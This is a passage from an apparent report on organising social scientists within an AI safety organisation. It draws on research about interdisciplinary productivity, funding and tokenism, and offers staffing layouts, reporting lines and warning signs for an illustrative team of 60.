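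Evidence from companies supports this. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a review by an expert committee that advises American research funders and universities, cites a pooled analysis of many earlier studies in which teams with members from different functions, such as marketing and finance, consistently performed better. Mixing education levels or lengths of service made no difference. The committee warns that most such research covers teams in general. Larger studies of science teams are scarce, partly because funders rarely pay for them and scientists are reluctant to take part. The committee says some scientists may doubt the methods of social science.

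Mixed work can cost the individuals who do it. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, examined 854 scientists at 52 American research centres with industry partners, and about 32,000 of their articles. They scored each article from 0 to 1 by the fields of the work it cited:

score = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article's references that belong to field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between fields i and j. The sum covers every pairing, including each field with itself. Suppose an article takes half its references from each of two fields. If the fields are close, with a similarity of 0.8, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.10. If they are distant, with a similarity of 0.1, the score is 0.45.

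Leahey and colleagues estimated that a scientist with a high score (the 80th percentile) publishes 24 articles, compared with 26 for one with a low score (the 20th percentile). If both published the same number of articles, the high scorer would collect 297 citations and the low scorer 253. But publishing less reduces citations, and after accounting for this, the overall effect of a high score on citations was slightly negative. Mixed articles also had more hits and more flops.

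Mixing fields slowed people down only when the fields were distant. When Leahey and colleagues counted fields without considering how different they were, the slowdown disappeared. Scientists who wrote separate articles for separate fields published more than others. The slowdown was also smaller for groups of authors who had worked together before. Peer review didn't seem to be the cause, since articles that mixed fields spent no longer with reviewers. A later summary, *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017), attributes the slowdown mainly to the earlier work of planning, coordinating and carrying out the research.

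Most of these scientists worked in the natural sciences or engineering, and all had published, so the sample leaves out anyone who gave up before publishing. Psychology and machine learning are fairly distant fields, so a manager should expect a new mixed group to be slow at first and should keep its members together once they have learned to work with each other.

Funders also favour narrower projects. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals made over five years to Australia's main scheme for basic research. Applicants had to list their project's research fields and give each a percentage. On the fitted curve, a proposal in a single field had about a 20.5% chance of funding, and one with the widest possible mix of fields had about 14.7%. The pattern held in nearly all fields, so it wasn't simply the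 result of weak disciplines lowering their partners' chances.

Bromham and colleagues couldn't say why mixed proposals were funded less often. Reviewers may lack the knowledge to judge every part of a mixed proposal, or mixed proposals may be worse on average. If a committee of engineers decides which internal projects get computing time, a safety organisation can easily guard against the first problem by adding somebody who can judge a study of people.

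More variety isn't always better. In *Pluralistic Collaboration in Science and Technology*, Halfon and Sovacool describe a review of nearly 100 papers on cooperation between natural and social scientists, which mentioned barriers 72 times and opportunities 46 times. That count is weak evidence, because people tend to write about what went wrong. Halfon and Sovacool also take a more useful case from Thomas Grammig's research, in which members of two technical development projects shared goals and theories at the start and set up ways of working together, but misread each other's actions until distrust ended the cooperation.

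Halfon and Sovacool favour mixed teams but think that collaborators will struggle if they differ in every way at once, including discipline, institution, values and preferred ways of working. Nobody has measured how much variety is too much. For a first round of hiring, though, it seems wise to bring in new disciplines without also introducing part-time contracts, a remote office and separate goals.

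### When one person stands for a group

A lone social scientist may have a hard time even among friendly engineers. The best-known account of why is Kanter's *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), based on a study of saleswomen in a large American company. The sales force of about 300 included about 20 women, spread across many offices, so a woman often had one female colleague or none.

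Kanter described three effects. People noticed everything the women did, which put the women under pressure to perform. The men became more aware of what they had in common and exaggerated how different the women were. They also pushed the women into familiar roles, such as mother or pet, whatever the women were like.

Kanter thought rarity itself caused these effects and sorted groups by their proportions. In a uniform group everyone is the same kind. In a skewed group the minority makes up about 15% or less, and Kanter called its members tokens. In a tilted group the minority is roughly 20% to 35%, large enough for its members to support each other and begin to affect the group, according to Psych Safety's summary of Kanter's book *Men and Women of the Corporation*. A group with a larger minority than that is balanced.

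Later researchers doubted that numbers explained so much. In *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* (1988), Lynn Zimmer argued that Kanter's theory overlooked women's lower status, and that there was little evidence that raising their numbers would by itself give them equal conditions. Janice Yoder reviewed more than a decade of research in *Rethinking Tokenism* (1991) and found the effects of tokenism only among women in occupations considered unsuitable for women. Yoder added that a sudden rise in the number of lower-status members could provoke a backlash from the majority.

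*Tokens in the Tower* (Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues, 2006) tested Kanter's theory directly among academics and found only partial support for it. The study compared settings where women were a very small minority with settings where they were a larger one. Women exaggerated the differences between the groups more than men did, but the proportions had hardly any effect.

This work applies to disciplines only by analogy. Kanter studied women in a sales force, and a psychologist among engineers doesn't face sex discrimination for having a different degree. But British synthetic biologists treated social scientists as representatives of the public or as fortune-tellers, roles similar to those that Kanter's salesmen gave their female colleagues.

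Status probably matters for disciplines too. A machine-learning engineer would be just as rare in a sociology department as a sociologist is in an AI company, but the sociologists would probably ask the engineer for help with their data. In an AI company, technical work carries the prestige, so a lone sociologist is both rare and seen as junior. Hiring a second sociologist makes the first less isolated, but only rank and authority can raise their status.

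### An illustrative organisation of 60

If a safety organisation with 60 people in six teams gave social scientists 5% of its posts, the share that American law reserves for the genome programme's research on ethics, it would have three social scientists, an average of half a person per team.

The director could have each of the three social scientists serve two teams, put them in one group that takes requests from everybody, or form a group that always has one member on a year's placement in a technical team. Suppose each works 44 weeks a year, spends one day a week learning the technical work, and needs 110 days to run a modest study of people.

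- **Spread out:** each spends two days a week answering questions from two teams. That leaves 88 days a year for research, so nobody finishes a study. Together they have 264 days, enough for two studies, but they have different managers and deadlines.
- **Grouped:** each spends half a day a week on questions, which leaves 154 days. The group has 462 days and can finish four studies.
- **Grouped with a placement:** the person on placement has 88 days and the others have 154 each. The group has 396 days and can finish three studies.

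| | Spread out | Grouped | Grouped with a placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency in technical work | Good, but divided between two teams | Slow to develop | Good for one person at a time, who can teach the others |
| Studies finished in a year | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Early access to decisions | Good in the meetings they can attend | Poor, since teams ask when a plan is nearly ready | Good in one team |
| Independence | Weak, because the engineers' manager reviews their work | Strong | Fairly strong, if the group's leader reviews their work |

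The placement means one fewer study a year, but it lets someone hear about one team's plans while they can still change. That seems worthwhile, because the social scientists who most affected the direction of laboratory research joined before anyone had chosen it. Grouping the social scientists together suits an organisation that mainly needs published research.

Dividing the three evenly among six teams makes little sense. The National Academies recommend starting with the tasks, then working out which skills and how many people they require. In this organisation, the first placement should go to the team that writes the rubrics for training the chatbot, because it could not manage without a social scientist. The team that tests whether models can break into computers and the team that studies models' inner workings could.

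Suppose that team has eight members, including the person on placement. One social scientist would make up 12.5% of the team, which Kanter would call a skewed group. Two would make up 25%, which she would call tilted. Putting two in every team would take 12 people, or 20% of the organisation, and most of the teams wouldn't need them. But sending two of the three to one team would leave the third alone, which is a reason to hire four, so that one pair can be on placement while the other runs studies. The case for pairs rests partly on Kanter's analogy and partly on the fact that two people with similar training can check each other's work.

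A psychologist, an economist and an anthropologist can't properly check each other's methods, even if they look like a varied group on a website. At least two of the first three hires should therefore share a method, such as running experiments. The third can use different methods, perhaps interviewing and observation.

An organisation of 20 would do better with two social scientists than with one, even though two would be 10% of its staff. If it can afford only one, it should hire someone experienced enough to commission studies from a university group and to know when the results are poor.

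### Rank and reporting lines

The first hire should be at the same grade as the technical team leads. Grade often determines who attends a planning meeting and how easily colleagues can dismiss an objection. A senior social scientist can also recruit the others, whom engineers would struggle to assess.

A well-known professor hired as leader may lend the organisation their name, attend two meetings a month and never learn the technical work. The job description can reduce this risk by requiring the leader to run at least one study a year and take the same fluency test as everyone else.

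The group's leader should report to the head of the safety organisation. A communications director would tend to value findings that make the company look good, and the head of one technical team would tend to put that team's requests first. During a placement, the host team can set the social scientist's daily work, but the group's leader should write the annual review after hearing from the hosts. If an engineer wrote the review instead, they might not be able to judge the research, and the social scientist would have a reason not to annoy them.

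However, managers can close a separate group in a single reorganisation, as Microsoft did with its Ethics and Society team. Social scientists spread across engineering teams may last longer, though perhaps by becoming ordinary members of those teams. A company can partly protect a separate group by giving its members permanent posts. According to the National Academies, universities often use temporary project money to pay people who help disciplines work together, and colleagues are more likely to misunderstand and undervalue them.

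Differences within a team cause more trouble when they line up with one another, as when all the social scientists are also young, on fixed-term contracts and seated on another floor. Researchers call the lines along which a team may split "faultlines", and the National Academies cite research linking them to more conflict, less information sharing and worse performance. Hiring a senior social scientist and a junior engineer into the same project would weaken such a faultline.

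### Pay, authorship and promotion

Engineers who can train large models usually have better-paid offers elsewhere than social scientists do, so the organisation may not be able to pay everybody equally. It can still use the same grades for all its researchers and explain openly why pay differs. It should also not tie social scientists' bonuses to launch dates or user numbers, because their job includes telling managers when to delay a launch.

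Promotion rules need to allow for slower publication. Leahey and colleagues estimated a difference of two articles in 26, which is small over a career. But a researcher who is still learning the other field in their first two years could easily have nothing to show a committee that counts papers. Universities have the same problem. i2Insights' *Promotion and tenure policies for interdisciplinary and collaborative research* (2017) describes guidelines that also give credit for leading teams and for turning results into rules of professional practice. The National Academies want universities to recognise different authorship roles and articles in journals outside a researcher's own discipline.

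For a safety team, the equivalent contributions include a new measure of dependence on a chatbot, a rubric that engineers use in training, or a change recorded in the decision log. The promotion committee should also consider whether the research was sound.

People who may go back to a university need papers that show what they did. The team can agree on the order of authors before a study starts, and plan two papers where the material allows. A psychologist could lead one on how people judged the model's answers, and an engineer could lead one on how the team trained the model. Leahey found that scientists who wrote separately for separate fields published more. The two papers shouldn't replace the joint report, which the organisation needs.

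### Time to learn the other field

If mixed research takes the most extra effort during planning and early work, the organisation has to set aside working hours for it. In the example, each social scientist spends a day a week learning. An organisation that doesn't reserve this time will probably lose it to urgent requests.

Engineers also need time to help with a study of people. If the seven engineers in the host team each spend two hours a week on it, that comes to 14 hours, a little over a third of a full-time job.

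Short training courses are no substitute for agreeing who is responsible for what. The National Academies describe a workshop of two half-days for university researchers who had funding to develop mixed projects. Afterwards participants felt readier to collaborate and trusted each other more, but they were no clearer about roles, goals or procedures. Dividing responsibility was one of the habits that predicted success in the projects Cummings and Kiesler studied, so a team could make better use of that day by writing down who decides what in its next study.

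Learning time can shrink as people become fluent, perhaps to half a day a week after the second year, but it shouldn't disappear.

### Signs that a layout is failing

Organisations tend to judge research teams by their publications, which come too late to show that a new team is in trouble. The National Academies recommend also tracking how members work together and how the team affects their skills and careers. The checks below cover all three, and a manager can do them in about a day, mostly from calendars and documents. The thresholds are a matter of judgement.

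| When | What to check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | Ask five engineers separately what each social scientist is responsible for | They give different answers, or say only "ethics" or "public relations" |
| Six months | Dates of requests for advice | More than half came after the team had fixed its plan |
| Six months | Calendars | Other work replaced more than half of the learning days |
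| Six months | Plans for studies | No study has a written question and a named owner |
| Twelve months | Finished work | The group has finished no study |
| Twelve months | Fluency test, repeated with new questions | Scores haven't risen since hiring |
| Twelve months | Written objections | There are none, or they stopped after the first few months |
| Twelve months | Credit | No social scientist has led a paper, test or internal report |

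The manager should check early for confusion about responsibilities because, as the National Academies note, clear roles matter most when a team is forming. Written objections are harder to interpret, because a year without any could mean that the engineers now ask for advice before they make plans. The manager should therefore compare the objections with the dates of the requests for advice. If requests still arrive late and nobody objects, the social scientists have probably stopped trying.

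Late requests mean the group is too far from the technical teams, and a second placement may help. Unfinished studies usually mean people are working alone or answering too many questions, so the manager should bring them together and limit the requests. If the engineers see a social scientist as the "ethics person", moving them to another team may only repeat the problem, and it would be better to make them responsible for a test the engineers need.

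A resignation is hard to interpret in a group of three, where one departure is a third of the staff. Somebody outside the reporting line should ask the person why they left, and ask again three months later, when they no longer need a reference.

Unless the warning signs are severe, the manager should wait the full year before moving people to different teams. New colleagues from distant fields work slowly together at first, and moving them after six months would put them through that slow period again.
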